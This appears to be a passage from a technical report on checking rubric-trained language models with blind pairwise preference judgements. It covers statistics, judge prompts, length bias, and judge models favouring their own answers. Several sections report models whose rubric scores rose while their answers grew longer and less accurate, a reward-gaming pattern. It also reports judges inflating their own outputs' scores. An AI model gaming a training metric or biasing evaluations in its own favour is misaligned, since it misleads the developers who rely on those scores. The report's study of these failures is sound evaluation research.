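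Leaving out ties can also remove much of the sample. Mahmoud and colleagues leave them out when comparing judges who use the rubric with judges who don't. Of their 500 medical prompts, 432 remain if a majority of the three judges decides the winner, but only 255 remain if all three must agree.

A win rate needs an interval, because another sample of prompts would have given a somewhat different number. Without ties, the 95% interval is approximately

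p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the win rate and n is the number of pairs. If a trained model wins 165 of 300 pairs, p is 0.55 and the square root is about 0.029. The interval runs from 49.4% to 60.6%. Since it includes 50%, the result does not establish that the trained model is better. It doesn't show that the models are equal either, because a true win rate of 60% would also fit.

A 55% win rate would need about 380 pairs before its interval excluded 50%. Even 380 pairs would often be too few to detect a model with a true win rate of 55%, because it will score below 55% about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting such a model requires about 780 pairs. With 150 pairs and no ties, the interval would exclude 50% only for a win rate above about 58%. Counting ties as half a win makes the interval somewhat narrower. The people's 71.0% in the table has an interval of about 66% to 76%.

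Resampling, also known as the bootstrap, gives an interval for the win rate without a formula. From 300 prompts, a program draws 300 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the win rate for this new sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

The program has to draw whole prompts, together with all the verdicts on them. If three judges each compare 300 pairs and always agree, their 900 verdicts contain no more information than 300. For a 55% win rate, the correct interval is then 49% to 61%, which includes 50%. Using n = 900 in the formula would narrow it to 52% to 58%, which would look like a real difference.

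Sometimes several prompts share a source. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write video scripts and reported that blind preferences from models and people support their scores. Their 596 test requests come from only 93 videos, and a model that handles one story badly may do so on every request based on it. For data like these, the program should resample whole videos.

Even a correct interval covers only the variation that comes from sampling prompts and answers. It doesn't cover variation between training runs, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge about the intervals on their reward curves. It also leaves out the error of a judge that favours the same model on every pair.

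### What to tell the judge

The shortest instruction is to say which answer is better. The judge must then decide what "better" means. One person may care most about accuracy and another about tone. A judge model will apply whatever preferences it acquired in training, possibly including one for long, heavily formatted answers.

A short list of qualities makes the question more specific. In one prompt, Lv and colleagues ask a judge model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but to ignore length. These instructions conflict somewhat, since depth and detail usually take more words. The conflict matters when testing a rubric-trained model, which may have learned to add detail even when it isn't needed. Weng and colleagues gave their human annotators a different list: instruction following, completeness, coherence, factuality, helpfulness and, where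 relevant, writing quality.

Mahmoud and colleagues go further in their rubric-free prompt by defining points on its seven-point scales. For factual correctness, 7 means no detectable errors, 5 means one or two, 3 means three or four, and 1 means five or more. They tell the judge to pay special attention to false claims and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one.

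This advice is sensible for medicine, but it favors short answers with few claims. An answer with 10 claims, one of them false, gets 5 for correctness, while an answer with 30 claims, three of them false, gets 3, even though its claims are just as reliable on average. Padding also lowers an answer's scores for both conciseness and relevance. Since rubric training tends to produce longer answers with more claims, the advice makes it harder for the trained model to win. Many patients would probably agree with these priorities, but a developer should repeat the comparison with a plainer instruction to see how much the result depends on them.

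The most detailed option is to give the judge model the same annotation guidelines that human annotators receive. Even guidelines that run to several pages are not a rubric, because a rubric lists what the answer to one prompt should contain, while guidelines explain how to compare answers to any prompt. Their writers haven't seen the answers, so they can't tailor the guidelines to one of the models. The guidelines also let the judge decide how much each quality matters in a particular case.

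The rubric for the question about vitamin B1 mostly rewards extra material. A reader following guidelines would instead consider what the person wanted to know, and could prefer the single word "beriberi" to a page about thiamine.

### A set of guidelines for people

Lv and colleagues publish the full guidelines they gave to 16 annotators, all with at least a master's degree. Each annotator sees a research question and two reports side by side, labelled "Report 1" and "Report 2" in random order. The annotator first notes what the question calls for, then reads both reports in full, and only then compares them on four dimensions.

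| Dimension | In a report's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the information need | Answers every part of the question, in the form requested | Answers a different, often easier question |
| Usefulness | Offers specific facts and evidence that can be verified | Offers generalities and padding |
| Completeness | Covers the important aspects in suitable depth | Skips parts of the question or lists points without analysis |
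| Coherence | Has a clear order and consistent terms | Contradicts or repeats itself |

The annotator has to choose one report and explain the main reason in one to three sentences. The guidelines warn against rewarding length, formatting or the number of citations. They suggest 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and the researchers flag any pair that took less than three minutes. At 12 minutes each, 300 pairs with three annotators per pair would take 180 hours of annotator time, which is why most developers turn to judge models.

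The guidelines set no fixed weights for the four dimensions, because the researchers wanted to learn how people balance them. When the dimensions conflict, the guidelines rank alignment first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. Difficult pairs usually involve such a conflict, so this order may decide many of them, and it could count against a rubric-trained model that improved mainly in completeness. Annotators still have to decide how serious each shortcoming is, which leaves far more room for judgement than a weighted sum does.

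Annotators can't declare a tie, because the researchers found in pilot studies that a tie option made the borderline pairs the noisiest part of the data. At least three annotators judge each pair, and the majority decides. If there is still no majority after a fourth annotator, the researchers discard the pair. This rule is a little puzzling, because three forced choices always produce a majority. It would make sense if at least three annotators had to agree, but the guidelines don't make that clear.

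Discarding disputed pairs is reasonable for training data but would distort a preference check. If the trained model wins 60% of 150 clear pairs and 50% of 150 disputed ones, its overall win rate is 55%. Discarding the disputed pairs would raise it to 60%. A check should keep them, either as ties or as split votes.

Lv and colleagues used these preferences to train a model that writes rubrics, so the same guidelines would not give a fully independent check on models trained with those rubrics. For other models, they are a good starting point. A short version for a judge model might read:

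> You will see a request and two answers, A and B. Work out what the person who wrote the request needed, and read both answers in full before you compare them. Choose the answer that would serve this person better. Consider whether it deals with the actual request, whether its claims are true, whether the person could act on it, and whether anything important is missing or hard to find. Decide how much each matters for this request. Length, headings, references and disclaimers count only if they help this person. An answer is not better just because it is short. Reply "A", "B" or "tie", and give your main reason in one sentence. Choose "tie" only if you would be equally happy to send either answer.

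This version allows ties and sets no order of priority. It includes the sentence about short answers because a warning only against length might make the judge favor short answers too much. The developer should settle the wording before seeing the trained model's answers, since it would be easy to add a warning about whatever that model does badly.

### Do written guidelines make judge models more accurate?

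In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) tested judge models with and without written guidelines. They collected 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties and had native speakers grade each answer from 1 to 5 for one of four qualities, such as fluency or local factual accuracy. They call their grading instructions rubrics, but in this report's terms they are annotation guidelines, because they describe what each grade means for a general type of question rather than what a particular answer should contain.

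Eight judge models graded answers from 1,766 of these pairs. Some saw one answer at a time and others saw both together. Without the guidelines, the judges saw only the names of the five grades. The researchers inferred the better answer from the judges' grades instead of asking for it directly, then compared the result with the human grades. Random guessing among win, loss and tie would be right about a third of the time. The table gives averages over the eight judges.

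| | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct winner or tie, one answer at a time | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| Correct winner or tie, both answers together | 55.8% | 56.8% |
| Accuracy of grades (macro-F1), one answer at a time | 22.3 | 26.5 |
| Accuracy of grades (macro-F1), both answers together | 35.2 | 35.9 |

Seeing both answers improved the judges' choice of winner by more than 15 points, while the guidelines improved it by about 2 points for single answers and 1 point for pairs. Two of the eight judges did slightly worse on pairs when they had the guidelines. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that judges do better when they can compare an answer with a written standard or a second answer, and that the guidelines add little once judges have a second answer. Showing the single-answer judges three graded examples helped them assign grades but hardly improved their choice of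 winner.

These guidelines describe grades, so the experiment doesn't directly test instructions for comparing answers, like those of Lv and colleagues. The human annotators had followed the same guidelines, which should have given the judges that received them an advantage, so a gain of only 1 point for pairs is not encouraging. The better reason to give a judge model full guidelines is that people and models then answer the same question, and readers can see what "better" meant.

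### Calibrating the judge against people

Before relying on a judge model for thousands of pairs, a developer should compare its verdicts with people's on a few hundred. The people and the judge get the same pairs and guidelines, and neither sees the other's verdicts. If the developer wants to adjust the judge's prompt, they can use half of the pairs for that and the other half for the final test.

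Lv and colleagues screened their human annotators in a similar way. Each had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. Someone choosing at random would pass less than 1% of the time, but someone who agrees with the researchers on 70% of pairs overall would pass about one time in four. Twenty pairs are enough to exclude careless annotators but not to measure a judge's accuracy. With 200 pairs, a measured agreement of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

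The judge models' verdicts have to be compared with people's pair by pair, because similar totals can hide many disagreements. Weng and colleagues report how many wins, ties and losses each group gave, but not how often the two groups agreed on the same pair. Their majority-verdict totals are consistent with agreement on anywhere from 14% to 83% of the pairs. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on about 43%. Actual agreement is probably well above that, but the totals aren't enough to confirm it.

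The direction of the disagreements matters too. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 40 of 200 pairs, with no ties. If the judge favours the trained model in 20 of these and the base model in the other 20, the trained model's win rate is correct. If the judge favours the trained model in 33 and the base model in 7, the win rate is 13 points too high, although agreement is 80% in both cases. A sensible standard for agreement is how often two people agree with each other on the same pairs.

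A judge that agrees with people about other models' answers may still misjudge the trained model's answers. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a Llama 4 judge that matched the human grades about as well as human annotators did. They then used another judge, trained on the same human grades, to improve a small Qwen model. In ten languages, the Llama judge preferred the improved model in 69.7% of comparisons and the original in 9.6%. Human raters preferred the improved model in 55.7% and the original in 35.2%. The two judges may have learned some of the same mistakes from their shared training data. Calibration on earlier answers would not have revealed this disagreement with the human raters, so calibration pairs should come from the two models being compared.

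The people also need to do the same task as the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their reference judges with experts only on single rubric criteria, so the comparison doesn't show how well the judges choose between two whole answers.

If the pairs that people judge are chosen at random, the developer can use their verdicts to correct the judge model's win rate. For example, the judge might give the trained model a win rate of 62% on 1,000 pairs. On the 200 of those that people also judged, the judge's figure might be 61% and the people's 55%. Subtracting the 6-point difference from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 56%. Its margin of error is about 6 points if the judge and the people disagree on a fifth of the pairs, and below 5 points if they disagree on only 8%. The 200 human verdicts alone would give a margin of 7 points, so a judge model saves much human work only if it agrees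 closely with people.

### What a paper should report

The table compares what two of these papers report about their preference checks.

| Fact | Weng and colleagues | Mahmoud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 150, from three public tests | 500 medical prompts in the main comparison |
| Judges | Four models and three people | Three models |
| Order | Both orders; opposite verdicts become ties | Both orders; grades averaged |
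| Ties | Reported, but combined with flipped verdicts | Left out of the comparison with rubric judges |
| Interval for the win rate | Not given | Not given in the main results |
| Agreement with people on the same pairs | Only totals | Not measured for preferences |

A reader also needs the exact instructions, the rule for choosing the checkpoint, and the names of any models that both helped with training and judged the result. Mahmoud and colleagues print their judge's prompt in full, so readers can see how it treats long answers. Where licences allow, the most useful thing to publish is the full set of answers with every judge's verdict in each order. Readers can then calculate the intervals, count the verdicts that flip when the order changes, treat ties as they prefer, and have their own annotators judge a sample.

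## How far a preference check can be trusted

A well-run preference check can still mislead. The judges may be poor at recognizing the better answer, or they may like the same features the training rubric rewarded, in which case the check repeats the rubric's mistake.

### Lawyers comparing and scoring the same work

Testing how well people recognize the better answer requires pairs in which one answer is designed to be better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, created these pairs for 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favour. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers with instructions to produce "excellent" work, 50 for "good" and 50 for "intermediate". The levels applied to six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance.

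The researchers recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Recovery of the intended order | Comparisons | Rubrics |
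|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation per task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements favouring the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks with "good" above "intermediate" | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "good" | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate" | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For rubrics, a single judgement in the second row means that one lawyer scored one answer above another, with equal scores counted as half.

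The first two rows look very different because the rank correlation pools the judgements of many lawyers. The correlation is 1 if a task's three levels are ranked in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Each task has about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, a majority of 17 will favour it about 93% of the time, so the pooled order can be almost perfect.

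By the same calculation, with 54.2% the majority would be right only about 64% of the time. More lawyers would help if the rubrics tended slightly to favour the better answer on every task. But if a rubric gives more points to the worse level on some tasks, extra lawyers will only confirm the wrong order there.

Pooling exaggerates the gap, so the 12.7-point difference between the single judgements (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6) is a fairer measure of the advantage of comparisons. A preference check also pools hundreds of verdicts, so it can identify the better model even when many verdicts are wrong. It is much less reliable for deciding which model answered a particular prompt better.

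The rubrics did poorly partly because they often failed to separate the answers. Two levels compared on a single criterion received the same points about three-quarters of the time. This isn't very surprising, since the same model wrote all the answers from the same documents, and the answers probably shared many facts. Another set of rubrics might have done better.

### What the legal results leave open

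The intended order comes from an instruction to a model, which may not have followed it well. When GPT-5.4 scored the answers with the rubrics, average points for good features rose from 9.4 for "intermediate" answers to 10.3 for "excellent" ones. Average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 3.0, so the "excellent" answers had slightly lower totals. Yang and colleagues show that ignoring deductions makes GPT-5.4's rubric scores match the intended order much better. But if the "excellent" answers did contain more faults, the deductions were right and the intended order was partly wrong. Deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

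Another reason for doubt is that lawyers with at least 20 years of practice favoured the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with three years or less did so in 74.6%. The least experienced group completed only 33 tasks, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Still, if the levels matched professional quality, one would expect senior lawyers to favour the higher level at least as often as junior ones.

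Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed on the better level 55.3% of the time. This is about what the win rate implies, since two people who each independently favour the higher level 66.9% of the time will agree in 0.669² + 0.331², or about 56%, of cases. The lawyers usually read different versions of the answers, and only three comparisons involved the same pair, so the study can't show how often two lawyers would agree about identical texts.

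All the tasks come from American commercial practice. Preference comparisons might work better or worse in medicine, where a patient with a quick question may value thoroughness less than a lawyer at a large firm does.

### How much of the preference is length

The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The lawyers can't have always picked the longer answer, or their choices would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. But length could still have influenced them.

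Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the difference in length. Twelve lawyers returned to judge 300 pairs they had seen before. The "excellent" answer in each pair stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the other to be longer at its original quality level. For example, if the "excellent" answer had 1,500 words and the other had 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. The "excellent" answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

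The researchers separate the effect of length (L) from the remaining advantage (Q) with a simple model:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Half the drop gives L = 13.3 points, so about two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage is associated with length. That leaves Q = 7.0 points, which means the "excellent" answer would win about 57% of the time against an answer of equal length. The 95% interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the advantage apart from length could be close to zero.

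This result considerably weakens the case for comparisons. A win rate of 57% is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

The 13.3 points may not all be bias. A model that has to write 2,000 words instead of 1,000 may add useful analysis, and a lawyer may be right to prefer the longer answer. The original comparisons also show no sign that larger differences in length had a larger effect. The higher level won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences in length and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest.

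Layout may also affect preferences. The researchers tried to predict each preference from surface features alone, such as word count, sentence length, readability, and the number of headings and list items. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The smaller model also ordered the levels more like the lawyers did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.611, compared with 0.375 for GPT-5.4. This closer match could arise because the lawyers and the smaller model both favor long, structured answers. If so, a judge can agree well with people without being good at recognizing quality.

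All eight judge models in the study recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the higher-level answer in 89.0% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. That could reflect excellent judgement or a strong preference for longer answers. The study doesn't show which, because it reversed the lengths only for people.

Rubric training tends to make answers longer, as it did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs. A preference judge biased towards long answers will therefore favour the trained model, even without access to the rubric, for much the same reason that the model scored well on the rubric.

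A developer can adapt the length reversal to check for this. Suppose the trained model wins 68% of comparisons, but only 52% when the base model writes answers that are longer by the same margin. L is then 8 points and Q is 10, so the estimated win rate at equal length is 60%. The developer should read some of the longer answers, because the estimate assumes that lengthening the base model's answers didn't otherwise change their quality. If the base model padded them with repetition, the trained model's advantage will look too large.

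### What a rubric still adds

Rubrics still have advantages over preference comparisons. When a model gets a low rubric score, a developer can look up the criteria it failed and check whether the marks are right. A lost comparison gives the developer only a verdict and perhaps a sentence of explanation. A rubric also makes the reader look for specific facts. Without one, someone comparing two replies about chest pain might prefer the calmer, clearer one without noticing that it never mentions an ambulance.

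In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a list of criteria helps a judge model choose between two answers. From existing collections in which people had marked the better answer, they selected 1,147 difficult pairs, including ones where the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident. Annotators then wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. The table shows how often four of the seven judges chose the answer that people preferred.

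| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the two weakest judges did worse than chance without a rubric. Much of this is due to the selection of pairs, many of which contain a worse answer that looks better. On ordinary pairs, judges probably make fewer errors and benefit less from a rubric, so these figures don't estimate their performance there. The figures do show that judge models without a rubric can prefer a worse answer because of its length, layout or tone.

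Most of the improvement requires a rubric written by people. In one example, a user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human criteria reward an answer that asks for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes a rate of 3%. More model-written criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the number of sampled rubrics rose from 4 to 32. With two human-written criteria per prompt, Gemini-3-Flash reached an accuracy of 75.4%.

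These findings support short rubrics written by people who understand the request, but offer much less support for the long, model-written rubrics that developers commonly use in training.

These findings also contradict the legal study less than they might seem to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared scoring answers one at a time with judging them in pairs, whereas Zhang and colleagues had judges choose between two answers with and without a list. Readers may do best when they compare two answers using a short list of points to look for. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics this way, but neither study tested it with human readers. In a preference check, people who haven't seen the training rubrics would have to write the list, because otherwise the check would bring back the criteria it is meant to avoid.

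### Why shared errors matter

A preference check that shares the rubric's errors provides weaker confirmation than one whose errors are unrelated. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a gain in rubric score reflects better answers. If the gain is real, a preference check will favour the trained model 90% of the time. If it isn't, a check with unrelated errors might favour the trained model 10% of the time. A win for the trained model then raises the probability that the gain is real from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

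Suppose the check shares the rubric's bias toward long answers, so it favours the trained model in 60% of the cases where the gain isn't real. The same win then raises the probability that the gain is real only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. More comparisons would narrow the interval around the win rate but wouldn't remove the bias.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Judge models may favour their own answers or those of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models that both wrote and marked answers. They began with instruction-following and programming tasks for which a program can check every criterion. For each judge, they calculated how often it passed a criterion that an answer had in fact failed:

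self-preference ratio = (share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes) / (average share for unrelated models)

If a judge wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' failures, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient to all models.

On the instruction-following test, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Some judges had much higher ratios on the programming test: 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 marked 97% of the programming criteria correctly, so its ratio is based on relatively few errors.

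On HealthBench, where no program can check the answers, Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, they found that GPT-5 gave itself over 4 points out of 100 more than the vote did, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave itself nearly 11 more. They also see favouritism within the Gemma family, because two larger Gemma judges overrated the 4B model by 3 to 4 points. This is weak evidence, since two small Qwen judges, from outside the family, overrated it by 4 to 5.

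Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they marked criteria. The researchers suggest that seeing another model's answer alongside its own helps a judge recognize its own. They compared the two methods only on the instruction-following test and only with open-weight judges. The judges saw the criteria in both cases, so the comparison doesn't directly test judging without a rubric. A panel of five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

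A typical preference check compares a trained model with its own base model, and neither is the judge, so any general preference the judge has for their model family should mostly cancel out. The risk of bias is greater if training has made the model write more like the judge, for example because it imitated the judge's answers. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured models trained on data the judges had generated. A model trained on the outputs of another company's model can therefore have an advantage when a model from that company is the judge.

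### Is it really self-preference?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies greatly overestimated how much judges favor their own answers in pairwise comparisons. If a judge answers a question wrongly, the question is probably hard for it. It may then vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, not because it recognizes its own work.

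To separate these explanations, the researchers replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge compares each with the same better answer. If it votes for both wrong answers equally often, its error has nothing to do with authorship:

self-preference = (average probability of voting for its own wrong answer) − (average probability of voting for another model's wrong answer)

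On a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, so it showed essentially no self-preference. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4%, which was 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 pairs, an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also occurred with other models' answers. In 44% of the experiments, the effect left after subtracting this shared part was zero or negative.

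Roytburg and colleagues don't deny that self-preference exists, and the average hides some large effects. Their control is also imperfect because one wrong answer can be worse than another. On open-ended tasks, they used other judge models to decide which answer was worse, and more of the effect remained on some of those tasks.

Their objection applies only partly to the rubric results, which already compare how the judge treats its own failures with how it treats other models' failures. Pombal and colleagues also grouped the programming answers by how hard they were to mark. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias there. The safest conclusion is that self-preference is real for some judges but much smaller than the older pairwise figures suggested.

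In a preference check, a judge that guesses when it is uncertain makes a real difference between models harder to detect, but a judge with self-preference, which favors answers in a familiar style, can create a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose the trained model gives the better answer in 70% of comparisons, but the judge can't tell which answer is better on 30% of the pairs. If it guesses on those and is right about the rest, the measured win rate is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50, or 64%. If it instead picks the trained model on all the uncertain pairs because the style is familiar, the measured win rate is 79%.

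### When training has already used the preferences

A preference check also loses independence if its guidelines or verdicts helped to create the reward. Lv and colleagues used their human comparisons of research reports to train a model that writes rubrics. For each question, the model wrote a rubric that a judge used to score the two reports. The rubric earned +1 if it gave the human-preferred report the higher score and −1 otherwise. The rubric's reward also included a judge model's rating of its quality and a one-point penalty for an invalid format. The researchers then used the resulting rubrics as rewards to train systems that write reports.

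This is a sensible way to turn fairly cheap comparisons into detailed feedback. But if the same annotators compared the final system's reports under the same guidelines, even on new questions, they would be applying a standard that had already shaped the system's training. Lv and colleagues keep separate questions for testing their rubric writer, which shows whether its rubrics predict these annotators' choices on new questions, but not whether other readers would make the same choices.

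The report-writing systems were tested on a separate benchmark, where judge models rate comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. This benchmark is a more independent check, though its criteria are close to the completeness, alignment and coherence in the annotators' guidelines.

The reward can also include preferences directly. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a chat model whose rubric score kept rising while its win rate on Arena-Hard fell. One of their remedies adds a score from a reward model trained on pairwise preferences. Much of that score overlaps with the rubric, so they predict it from the rubric scores and reward only the remainder. For example, if an answer's predicted preference score is 0.5 standard deviations above average and its actual score is 0.8 above, the remainder is 0.3 before rescaling.

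A developer hopes a preference check will show whether readers like or dislike something the rubric misses. Adding that remainder to the reward may well improve the answers, but it makes a later win in pairwise comparisons weaker evidence. Xia and colleagues use Arena-Hard to evaluate this method too, and its judge is a different model from the reward model, so the test keeps some independence.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained against one judge gave answers that also won on a public pairwise benchmark with a different judge. Judge models can share some weaknesses, so changing the judge isn't enough to make the check independent.

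When a preference check shares part of its standard with training, a loss for the trained model can still be informative. The overlap should have helped the model, so the loss is hard to dismiss. A win needs more careful interpretation because the overlap may account for it.

### Conditions for independence

The two studies of self-preference and the cases of reuse suggest what a developer should require before treating a preference check as a second measurement:

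- **No reuse in training.** The guidelines and the annotators' verdicts must not have helped to write the training rubrics, train the judge or produce any part of the reward. Broad goals such as accuracy will always overlap. Giving the rubric writer the same document that the annotators follow is a much closer connection.
- **Unrelated judges.** The training judge can't also judge the preference check, and neither should the model that wrote the training rubrics or supplied answers to imitate. Other models from the same families are second best. Some of the verdicts should come from people, because judge models from different companies may still share errors.
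- **No selection.** If the developer uses the check to choose a checkpoint or adjust the training, the final comparison needs new prompts, and preferably new annotators as well.
- **A test for shared tastes.** Judges who have no connection with the training can still favour long or heavily formatted answers. The developer should reverse or match the lengths and see whether the result holds. Human readers need this test too, as the lawyers' verdicts show.

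The first three conditions concern how the developer organized the work, which a paper can document. The last requires an experiment, and passing it rules out only the biases the developer tested for, so independence is a matter of degree.

Weng and colleagues' check partly meets these conditions. Their training reward includes a judge's overall rating, which is close to a preference judgement, and two of their judge models were related to models used in training. The human annotators had no connection to the training, so their verdicts are better evidence that the trained model's answers improved.

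## When the preference check and the rubric score disagree

Mahmoud and colleagues found the sharpest conflict between the two measurements in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, which had little judge error. They compared the run's last checkpoint with the base model on 500 prompts. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the pairs of responses with the rubric and again without it. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't.

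### The medical reversal in detail

In the comparison without the rubric, the judges graded each answer from 1 to 7. The table gives averages over the three judges.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
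| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges rated the trained model's answers higher on coverage but lower on everything else. Taken individually, the judges also preferred the base model: GPT-5.4 on 73.0% of prompts, Gemini 3 Pro on 72.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 68.0%.

The trained model's lower grade for factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than less reliable claims, because the scale counts errors and its answers are almost three times as long. A patient who reads the whole answer will still come across more false statements.

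The two headline percentages differ slightly from those in the paper's table of majority verdicts, which leaves out ties and gives 86.3% and 82.2%. The difference may come from how ties were counted. The reversal holds either way, because without the rubric the base model won 355 of the 500 prompts, or 71%, even if every prompt left out of the table is counted as a win for the trained model.

The same table shows how the verdicts line up prompt by prompt.

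| | Base model wins without the rubric | Trained model wins without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Base model wins with the rubric | 51 | 8 |
| Trained model wins with the rubric | 304 | 69 |

The judges without a rubric preferred the base model's answer 86% of the time when it won with the rubric, and 82% of the time when the trained model's answer won with the rubric. The rubric result therefore hardly helps to predict which answer wins without it. The two sets of verdicts agree on 27.8% of prompts, and unrelated verdicts with the same totals would agree on 26.6%.

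The conflict is much milder on HealthBench prompts, where physicians wrote the rubrics. Among 718 pairs without ties, the trained model won 67.8% when judged with the rubric, while the base model won 56.7% when judged without it. The overall grade fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02, with smaller drops in conciseness (−1.38), correctness (−0.42) and relevance (−0.27). Completeness rose by 0.84, and safety barely changed.

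On HealthBench, the rubric verdicts and the preference verdicts are also related. When the physicians' rubric favoured the base model's answer, the judges without a rubric agreed 74% of the time. When it favoured the trained model's answer, they split almost evenly. Overall agreement was 58.5%, compared with about 48% for unrelated verdicts. This suggests that the RubricHub rubrics cause part of the conflict, because the physicians' rubrics are closer to what the judges prefer without a rubric. But the trained model's answers were also shorter on HealthBench, which would reduce the conflict if the judges dislike long answers.

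For all four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues report comparisons judged by GPT-5.4 alone.

| Run | Change in overall grade, without a rubric |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak training judge | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong training judge | −0.95 |
| Science, weak training judge | −1.65 |
| Science, strong training judge | −0.31 |

In every run, the trained model won on completeness but lost on correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. Even in the mildest case, the science run with the strong judge, it won only 37.6% of comparisons overall. Using the strong judge reduced the decline by more than half in medicine and about four-fifths in science, so judge error probably caused much of the decline in the weak-judge runs. Some of the improvement may also come from length, since models trained with the strong judge wrote shorter answers than those trained with the weak one.

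### Blind comparisons in four subjects

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison with other models and judges, and the result depended on the subject. It compared the base model, Qwen3-4B, with models trained with the usual weighted sum. The judges saw the prompt and two anonymous answers, and were instructed to consider, in order, whether an answer dealt with the request, suited the person, was accurate and avoided unnecessary length. Each pair appeared in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The pairs in each subject came from three training runs.

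| Subject | Judge | Base wins | Ties | Trained wins | Base's share, ties left out | Base's share, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 136 | 93 | 71 | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| Medicine | GPT-5.6-luna | 229 | 55 | 16 | 93.6% | 85.5% |
| Science | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 35 | 262 | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| Science | GPT-5.6-luna | 151 | 134 | 15 | 90.3% | 72.7% |
| Dialogue | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45 | 117 | 138 | 24.3% | 34.5% |
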